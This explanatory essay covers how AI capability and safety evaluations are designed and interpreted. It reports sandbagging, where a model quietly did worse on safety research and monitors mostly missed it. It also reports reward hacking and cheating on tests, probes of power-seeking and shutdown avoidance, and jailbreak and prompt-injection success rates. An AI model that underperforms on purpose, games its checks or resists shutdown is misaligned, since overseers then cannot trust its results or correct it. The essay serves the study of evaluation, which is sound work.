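The details point to another explanation, a difference in the kind of work tested. The public tasks were one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving them out removed RE-Bench, so the check compared different kinds of work as well as public and private tasks. A comparison within HCAST would separate the two better, but METR found only two public HCAST tasks on which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had not already passed every attempt. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 83% on one of these and stayed at 0% on the other. The task it improved on requires finding a formula that fits some data, which is arguably an optimisation problem, like those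 in RE-Bench.

This, together with Anthropic's statement that it had not trained on the tasks, makes a real gain in one kind of work the more likely cause. But two tasks provide little evidence. The check would be far more informative if METR had private tasks that closely resembled RE-Bench.

SWE-Bench Pro has the same problem. The AI company Morph reports that Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on a private set taken from commercial software. The ten-point gap could come from leaked answers, harder private tasks or both.

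### Changing the software around the model

Results depend on the test conditions, even with a perfect set of tasks. METR measured this when it moved from Vivaria, test software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the original TH1 tasks in both systems.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
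| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

All five Inspect estimates are inside the Vivaria intervals, but this is a weak test because those intervals mostly reflect luck in the choice of tasks, and both sets of estimates used the same tasks. METR therefore used a paired test, which compared each model's two success rates on every task and tested whether the average difference was too far from zero to be due to chance.

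GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. If the software made no difference and each test had the usual 5% false-positive rate, two or more of the five tests would show a significant difference only about 2% of the time. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold led to slightly better performance.

Sonnet 4.5's 34% gain was not significant, although it is about as large as GPT-4o's loss. A few changed results on tasks near the halfway point can move a horizon a long way without much changing the average over the whole suite. The task-by-task results also show no clear cause. Success was higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three.

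Epoch AI made a bigger change to its SWE-bench Verified runs on 12 February 2026, when it upgraded the scaffold, the computing environments and the limits on how much text a model could read and write. Key models performed significantly better when retested. Epoch AI treats the new results as a separate series, and its main chart now omits the earlier ones. This is sensible because a line through both series would show a jump in February caused by the upgrade, not by new models.

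The current scaffold is simple. The model repeatedly takes an action, sees the result and gets a reminder of its remaining budget. It has tools for running commands and editing files, and the limits are high enough that Epoch has seen models hit them only when something went wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop.

Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers. Excluding them would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's official leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Switching scaffolds has a much larger effect, changing results on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

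A tester can reasonably either give every model the same simple scaffold or give each model the best product built for it. A shared scaffold makes comparisons fairer, though it may suit some models better than others. Using the best product gives a closer estimate of what the model can do, but part of the score is then due to the product.

A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Anyone may host an open-weight model, and Epoch found hosts that cut answers short or returned empty ones. One host ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so its results were the same at all three levels. These problems were worst for newer models. The first scores for a new open-weight model are therefore more likely than most to rise later, as hosts fix their bugs.

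Small changes in prompt wording seem to matter less than they once did, at least on simple tests. Epoch tried several prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and one model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce that range.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

Time limits sometimes cause the difference in scores between scaffolds. When the Terminal-Bench auditors replaced OpenAI's own scaffold with a general one called Terminus 2 and kept the model the same, accuracy fell by as much as 29.9 points. Allowing more time and resources for each task closed the gap. The model could do the work with either scaffold, but it ran out of time with the general one. Both scores are correct for a user with the same time limit, but the lower one understates the model's ability.

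The definition also has to include the number of attempts. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, describes a programming benchmark that now gives each model three attempts at a task. It publishes both pass@3, the share of tasks the model passes at least once, and pass^3, the share it passes all three times.

If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, its pass@3 score is 87.5% and its pass^3 score is 12.5%. If it always passes 40% of the tasks, always fails another 40% and has a 50% chance on the rest, the scores are 57.5% and 42.5%. The average success rate is 50% in both cases. The pass@3 score is more useful to someone who can check the work and discard failures, while pass^3 is more useful to someone who has to rely on every result. A tester who switches from single attempts to pass@3 will report a higher score for the same model.

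Giving a model tools can raise its score more than giving it extra tries. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries at each problem, and 32% when it could run Python code.

Because of these choices, three different figures can each be called "the best score" on SWE-Bench Pro. In October 2026, Morph listed 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by its maker, alongside Muse Spark's 61.5% and 51.5% under a standard setup. These figures don't show how the two models compare.

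### Gains and losses that cancel out

Better elicitation usually raises estimates, because a tester who tries more prompts, tools and budgets and reports the best result can keep the old setup if no new one beats it. Estimates may not rise if the tester switches setups for other reasons, as METR did with Inspect. Luck can also inflate estimates, because the best of several equally good setups will look better than it is, just as the top scorer among equal models does. Choosing the setup on separate tasks, as METR does with its development set, avoids this inflation.

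Closing loopholes lowers estimates because it removes passes that the model did not earn. Epoch deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix and blocks internet access so that models cannot look up the answers. Such measures may lower stronger models' scores more, because those models are better at finding loopholes. Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's board game benchmark.

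Testers often correct a test and change its conditions at the same time, then publish a single new score. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, eight of them by copying answers. The tester blocks the copying, and the model passes only one of those eight properly, so its score falls to 53. A better scaffold then adds seven passes, which returns the score to 60. The published score is unchanged, although the number of tasks the model solved without copying rose from 52 to 60.

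The remedy is to rerun the model with each change made separately. The extra runs cost money, and old models may no longer be available. A less expensive option is to read the transcripts of the original run and count how many passes came from cheating, which at least separates the loss from the gain.

Version numbers can also mark a break with earlier results. According to the release notes, Terminal-Bench 4.0 does this because the update changed both the tasks and the computing resources. The update repaired nineteen tasks and dropped eight: two that every recent model family always solved, two with public solutions, two with other problems and two that models refused to do.

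### Ability and willingness

A refusal counts as a failure, but it is weak evidence that the model could not have done the task. Refusals are easy to see, however. Dropping those two tasks from Terminal-Bench would raise the score of a model that refused them, and a reader of the release notes would know why.

Undisclosed underperformance is harder to deal with. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

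Matching the tasks exposed the problem. A tester who had only the safety version would have measured 10% and underestimated the model by more than a third. More attempts would have made that estimate more precise, but it would still have been too low, and a bigger budget or a better scaffold would not obviously overcome the model's reluctance. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so reading transcripts is not a reliable safeguard either.

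Even the 16% is only the model's result under the more favourable framing, and another framing might raise it further. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about ability than a high one. Passing a sound test without cheating shows that a model can do the work, but it may fail because it is unable, badly equipped or unwilling.

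## Dangerous capabilities: what a first success changes

Testers who look for dangerous abilities often want to know whether a model can do something at all, such as take over a company's computer network without human help. For this purpose, the best result across all the tests matters, not the average success rate. A model that fails 19 break-in tests and passes the twentieth has shown that it can break into a network, even though its average success rate is only 5%.

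### Why the best result only rises

New tests can raise or lower an average, but they cannot lower the best result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests. Its expected average is 5% whether it takes 20 tests or 200. Its chance of passing at least one test is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, with 20 tests and 87% with 40. Doubling the number of tests therefore makes a tester more likely to report that the same model has the ability.

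This works only if the tests differ from one another. If the 20 are really four tests in five versions each, and the model always gets the same result on every version of a test, the chance of at least one pass is 19%. Fifty versions of each would not raise that chance.

The passes also have to be valid, because false ones add up in the same way. If each test has a 1% chance of recording a success that the model didn't earn, 20 tests have an 18% chance of recording at least one. Cheating can produce such false passes, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. One false pass among many results hardly changes an average, but it can be the only evidence that a model can do something, so somebody has to read the record of that run. Throwing out a false success is also the main way an estimate of this kind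 can fall.

### What a run of failures rules out

When a model fails every attempt, its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. If the model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ten failures give a bound of 26%, and 100 failures give 3%. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 failures.

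These bounds are less reassuring than they look, because they limit the success rate per attempt and an attacker may make many attempts. A model whose success rate is at the bound has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another n attempts. So if a model fails all 100 attempts in testing, an attacker who also makes 100 attempts could still have a 95% chance of success. Some attackers can't retry this freely, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders, but others can.

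The bound also holds only for tasks like those the tester tried. Models tend to pass a given agent task every time or never, so ten failures on one simulated network provide little more evidence about networks in general than a single failure. With n = 1, the bound is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. The bound is also specific to the elicitation methods the tester used, and it assumes the model was trying to succeed.

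### The UK's simulated networks

AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where an attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model completed one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

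Progress was more gradual than the first success suggests. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. When a task has many steps, steady progress can lead to an abrupt first success. If the 32 steps were independent and any failure ended the attempt, raising the chance of success at each step from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. Evaluators can therefore use the number of steps completed to spot an approaching first success while the success rate is still zero.

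The step counts are also better evidence than the success counts that Mythos Preview was the stronger model. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 11% to 60% (by the Wilson interval). Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but its true rate could be as high as 26%. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three successes were Mythos Preview's.

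AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts.

Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly reached the rest, so the failure doesn't show that it is weak at attacking industrial systems. When a model fails an early step in an attack, the test can't measure how it would have done on the later ones.

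The estimate changed again a month later, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. These results came from a different model with the same name, so they did not strictly revise the earlier estimate. The rise from three to six could easily be luck, as two equally good versions would differ by that much in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss, though that result also rests on only a few runs.

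The same post shows how the purpose of a test affects its design. To track progress over time, AISI uses a separate set of shorter cyber tasks and limits models to 2.5 million tokens of text per task. Without the limit, recent models would pass so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons. AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what models can do. That is reasonable for measuring a consistent trend, but a test with this limit would be a bad way to look for a first success. On the ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

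### Twelve successes out of twelve

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its security is stronger than that of The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave any route open. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

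Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Applied in reverse, the formula for the no-success bound gives a true success rate of at least 78% on this range for 12 successes in 12 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

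There is little doubt, then, that these models could do this task, but several of the test conditions made it easier than an attack on a real company.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but the public versions would refuse many of the same requests, so the result overstates what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. These runs therefore don't show whether the models would have stayed hidden from a security team, or moved fast enough that detection wouldn't have mattered. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, and adds that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise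 any hardened organisation.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Because the models did not have to break in from outside, their successes are evidence about what they can do once they have a foothold, but very little evidence about whether they could gain one. Cooling Tower had the opposite problem, because an early obstacle made it hard to tell how models would do on the later steps. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should let it measure the two abilities separately.

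If a model fails from the outside position, the December result would still hold for an attacker who starts inside, as attackers sometimes do, for example with stolen access. The failure would not imply that capability has fallen or that the earlier result was a mistake.

The effect of other conditions is harder to judge. Help Net Security lists a Windows protection that AISI had to turn off for technical reasons, software updates from before September 2026, and a narrow goal. The network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual now. But it had no real users and none of the old, neglected equipment that gives attackers an easy way in, and Haigh notes that it may be more secure than many live networks. AISI treats the results as a minimum because it thinks better software around the model, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

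The comparison between models holds despite most of these caveats, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced much the same network and never succeeded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security firm Irregular, shows a more gradual improvement between the same two models. On Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on challenges rated Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved a challenge rated Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels don't reliably show what is difficult for a model. These gains are large, but much smaller than a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. A single range gives an all-or-nothing result that depends on its difficulty, and Zero Energy's difficulty fell between the two models' abilities.

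AISI's forecasters missed this even though they had raised their forecasts throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

### Ahead of trend in one skill, unclear in another

"Cyber capability" includes several skills, and tests may cover one much better than another, as with Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each skill separately.

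To measure how well models exploit known weaknesses, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capability index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap a little, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but even the lower end of its interval is ahead of the trend.

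Some people had argued in the spring that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI found two reasons they had looked that way. Some of the early comparisons used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview, and many of the benchmarks were too close to saturation to show a large gap. Newer and harder benchmarks then revealed one. That part of the change in the released model's estimate came from growing coverage.

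An index built from averages can miss a first success entirely. Epoch knew that the newer Mythos Preview had completed the Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. But Epoch's index uses the average number of steps completed, which AISI had not published for Cooling Tower, so Epoch had to leave the result out.

Epoch had no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so it relied on indirect evidence. The number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That number depends on how hard the organisations search as well as on how capable the models are, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search. If the organisations searched 3.6 times as hard and found as many vulnerabilities per unit of effort as before,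 the number would reach May's level without any improvement in the models.

Other evidence is mixed. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that it beat the project's existing tools. Other AI tools had already searched curl and left few flaws to find, so this result is only weak evidence against a large advance. A more useful experiment would give older and newer models the same code and the same budget. Until someone runs it, the size of any improvement over earlier models remains unclear, which does not mean there was none.

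### A lower estimate in biology

Biology evaluations often measure *uplift*, or how much AI helps a person. They estimate it by comparing success rates, so new evidence can lower the estimate as well as raise it.

Written tests had suggested that the uplift might be large. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people behind the first large laboratory trial. But such tests of a model's knowledge don't measure whether a beginner can apply it at a laboratory bench.

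*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety filters were off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without human help, on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

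The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Five people succeeded without AI, so knowing only that someone could do the task would not have shown whether AI helped. Comparing success rates is more informative, but there were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have changed the ratio of the rates from 0.79 to 1.18. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

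The researchers therefore also pooled the results of all the tasks in a hierarchical model, which gave an estimated uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the other interval by coincidence.) People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The pooled analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, but the trial as a whole better supports a modest benefit than no benefit.

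The measured gain was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory interval. The two ratios needn't agree, since one measures accuracy and the other measures completed tasks. But the gap is too wide to attribute to sampling error, and it suggests that a large gain on digital work can shrink a great deal in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reaches a similar conclusion.

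The reason it shrinks affects how long the lower estimate will last. One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Consistent with this, participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may not help beginners much more.

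The models' own mistakes were another, temporary obstacle. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 were more accurate. This was a new analysis of the old trial, and better advice does not guarantee that more beginners would finish, but it is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to the models of late 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder with or without AI.

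Before the trial ended, experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the results and one another's estimates. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

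### From a small revision to a new category

AI companies act on such evidence through *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a delay. A model is either over a threshold or not, even though the estimate of its ability can change by any amount.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates models' cyber abilities as High or Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models High. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reports, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

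That change has an exact date, but the model itself need not have changed then. Suppose a company measures some ability on a scale where a higher category starts at 70. It estimates a model at 60, with an interval that reaches 68, and so rules out the higher category. A few new tests then raise the estimate to 63 and the top of the interval to 71. Although the estimate rose by only three points, the company now has to treat the model as if it might be in the higher category.

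Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a company needs good coverage to stay below the threshold. With the estimate still at 60, an interval reaching 72 would also have put the model over the threshold, and more testing might later bring it back under. But under a policy that waits for a demonstrated success, a company that tests little will seldom cross the threshold. The "cannot rule out" rule is therefore safer, though it has a drawback when the model turns out to be harmless.

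Astra's category had not changed by December, but positive evidence had also emerged and strengthened the case for it. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI considers the behaviour it saw on Zero Energy to support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. This evidence comes from one simulated network with no defenders and a head start. It mainly supports the route to the threshold that involves new attacks on hardened targets, and bears much less on the route that requires success against many real critical systems.

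OpenAI responded by delaying Astra's release and strengthening its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate above 90% is not enough by itself, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each request independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, ten requests would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. That figure is not a forecast, because attempts by one person are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers high-risk.

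Such safeguards also protect only the models that have them. Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, says open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months in AISI's reporting, and he expects open-weight models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

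## Rates of rare misbehaviour

Testers can show that a model is able to break into a network by getting it to do so once, but to measure its *propensity* to do harmful things unasked, they need to estimate how often it does them. Propensity can fall while ability rises. For example, a model may get better at hacking but become less inclined to hack things it shouldn't.

Very low rates matter because people use AI models so much. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses, a billion uses will produce about 1,000 cases. A test of 10,000 runs would probably miss the behaviour, because the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. By the no-success bound, 10,000 clean runs are compatible with any rate up to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 cases in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

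### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to learn more from a small test. A model's answers vary at random, so it may refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a single answer to a query shows the unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A query with a probability of one in a thousand is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion, but the model would almost certainly pass an ordinary test on either.

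The tester first measures this probability for every query in the test. If the behaviour is producing one specific harmful sentence, the tester can calculate the probability directly from the model's word-by-word probabilities, however small it is. Otherwise the tester has to sample many answers to each query and count how many show the behaviour.

Next, the tester looks at the highest probabilities, since the riskiest queries usually account for most of the danger. The riskiest of 1,000 queries falls roughly at the top 0.1% of all queries, and the riskiest of 100,000 at the top 0.001%. The tester tries to predict the risk of the second from that of the first.

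For this, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, shows that the highest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. They assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the tail obeys

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are constants. The equation describes a straight line, which the tester fits to the ten highest scores and extends to rarer queries.

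Suppose the top 1% of queries starts at an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^8, and the top 0.1% at 1 in 10^6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the Gumbel assumption, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Expected probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
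| 10,000 | 4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |

A small error in the test produces a larger error in the forecast. If the exponent for 1,000 queries had been 5.5 instead of 6, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 400, six times as high. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast less sensitive to such errors, but ten is still a small number.

The same line gives the chance that at least one answer in a large deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

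To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

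That is impressive, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A developer would want to know whether a given forecast was likely to be that far off, and the researchers list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

A second experiment was closer to unprompted misbehaviour. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as health assistant, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions where a forecast is most useful, those where no prompt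 in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice. A model may also act differently with real tools than it does when answering multiple-choice questions.

The largest forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, because the researchers needed to know the true result to check each forecast. Forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 test queries is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody can check whether the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same population. Past use may be a fair guide to future use for some risks, but attackers adapt to each model and people keep finding new uses for it.

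### Measuring small probabilities with fewer runs

Later work has looked for ways to measure the small probabilities themselves with less compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often. They then reduce the weight of each harmful answer in proportion to how much more likely the unsafe version was to produce it than the original model was.

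Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version does so half the time. Out of 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 250 harmful answers, with an average weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the true rate, 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would produce no harmful answers 95% of the time. The paper reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples. Since the method works one query at a time, it could supply the elicitation probabilities that the Gumbel forecast needs, and Jones and colleagues had suggested importance sampling for that purpose. Changing a model's internal activity requires access that outside evaluators of closed models often lack.

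*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only the model's answers. A program might test 100 prompts, keep the ten with the worst answers, and use those to generate 100 more prompts whose answers are at least as bad. If it repeats the selection and generation until it has done them three times, and 20 of the last 100 answers reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. This takes about 400 answers, while direct sampling would need about 100,000 to find 20 such cases.

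Eshra and colleagues experimented with extremely long answers and endless repetition, both of which come in degrees. A behaviour with no milder form would be harder to approach in stages. Their prompts are also artificial, built from the internal vocabulary of another model, and the estimates varied a lot with the choice of that model. They therefore present their results as controlled comparisons and not as rates for real use. They note that OpenAI's method simulates realistic use but can't measure very rare behaviours.

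### Twenty-five chances to cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks. One measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Cheating rate |
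|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The precision of these figures depends on how much cheating varies between scenarios, just as between-task variance limits the precision of capability scores. A model might score 4.1% because it cheats in about one run in 25 in every scenario, in which case more runs would make the estimate more precise. Or it might cheat nearly every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24. The standard error would then be about 4 percentage points, no matter how many times Gray Swan ran those scenarios. If 4% of all such scenarios trigger cheating, a random sample of 25 would include none of them 36% of the time, and the model would appear never to cheat.

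The second pattern is quite plausible, since results on agent tasks are usually all or nothing too.

Adding scenarios could easily change the top of the ranking. Each of the 25 current scenarios counts for 4 percentage points of a model's cheating rate, and only 3.3 points separate GPT-6.2 Astra from the two Claude models. Three other OpenAI models fall between them, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If Gray Swan added one scenario in which Astra always cheated and the Claude models never did, Astra's rate would rise to 4.6% and theirs would fall to 3.9%.

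Three scenarios of this kind would reverse the order of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and twelve would put Fable 5.2 behind Grok. So the tracker is good evidence that some models cheat far more than others on this sort of task, but weak evidence about which leading model is the most honest.

If Gray Swan added scenarios by looking for loopholes that the best models still exploit, those models' rates would rise. If companies trained their models on the published scenarios, the rates would fall, perhaps without much change in how often the models cheat elsewhere.

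GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1% in the cyber evaluations where AISI found cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 is more honest than a model that scored 14% on Gray Swan's scenarios, because the opportunities to cheat were different.

The tracker's ranking of companies also changes for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica reports that Google, which made the model with the highest cheating rate in the table, also made the two models that resisted these attacks best, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Attackers compromised Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, which would be about 0.16% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The 2.3% is therefore not comparable to a cheating rate per run.

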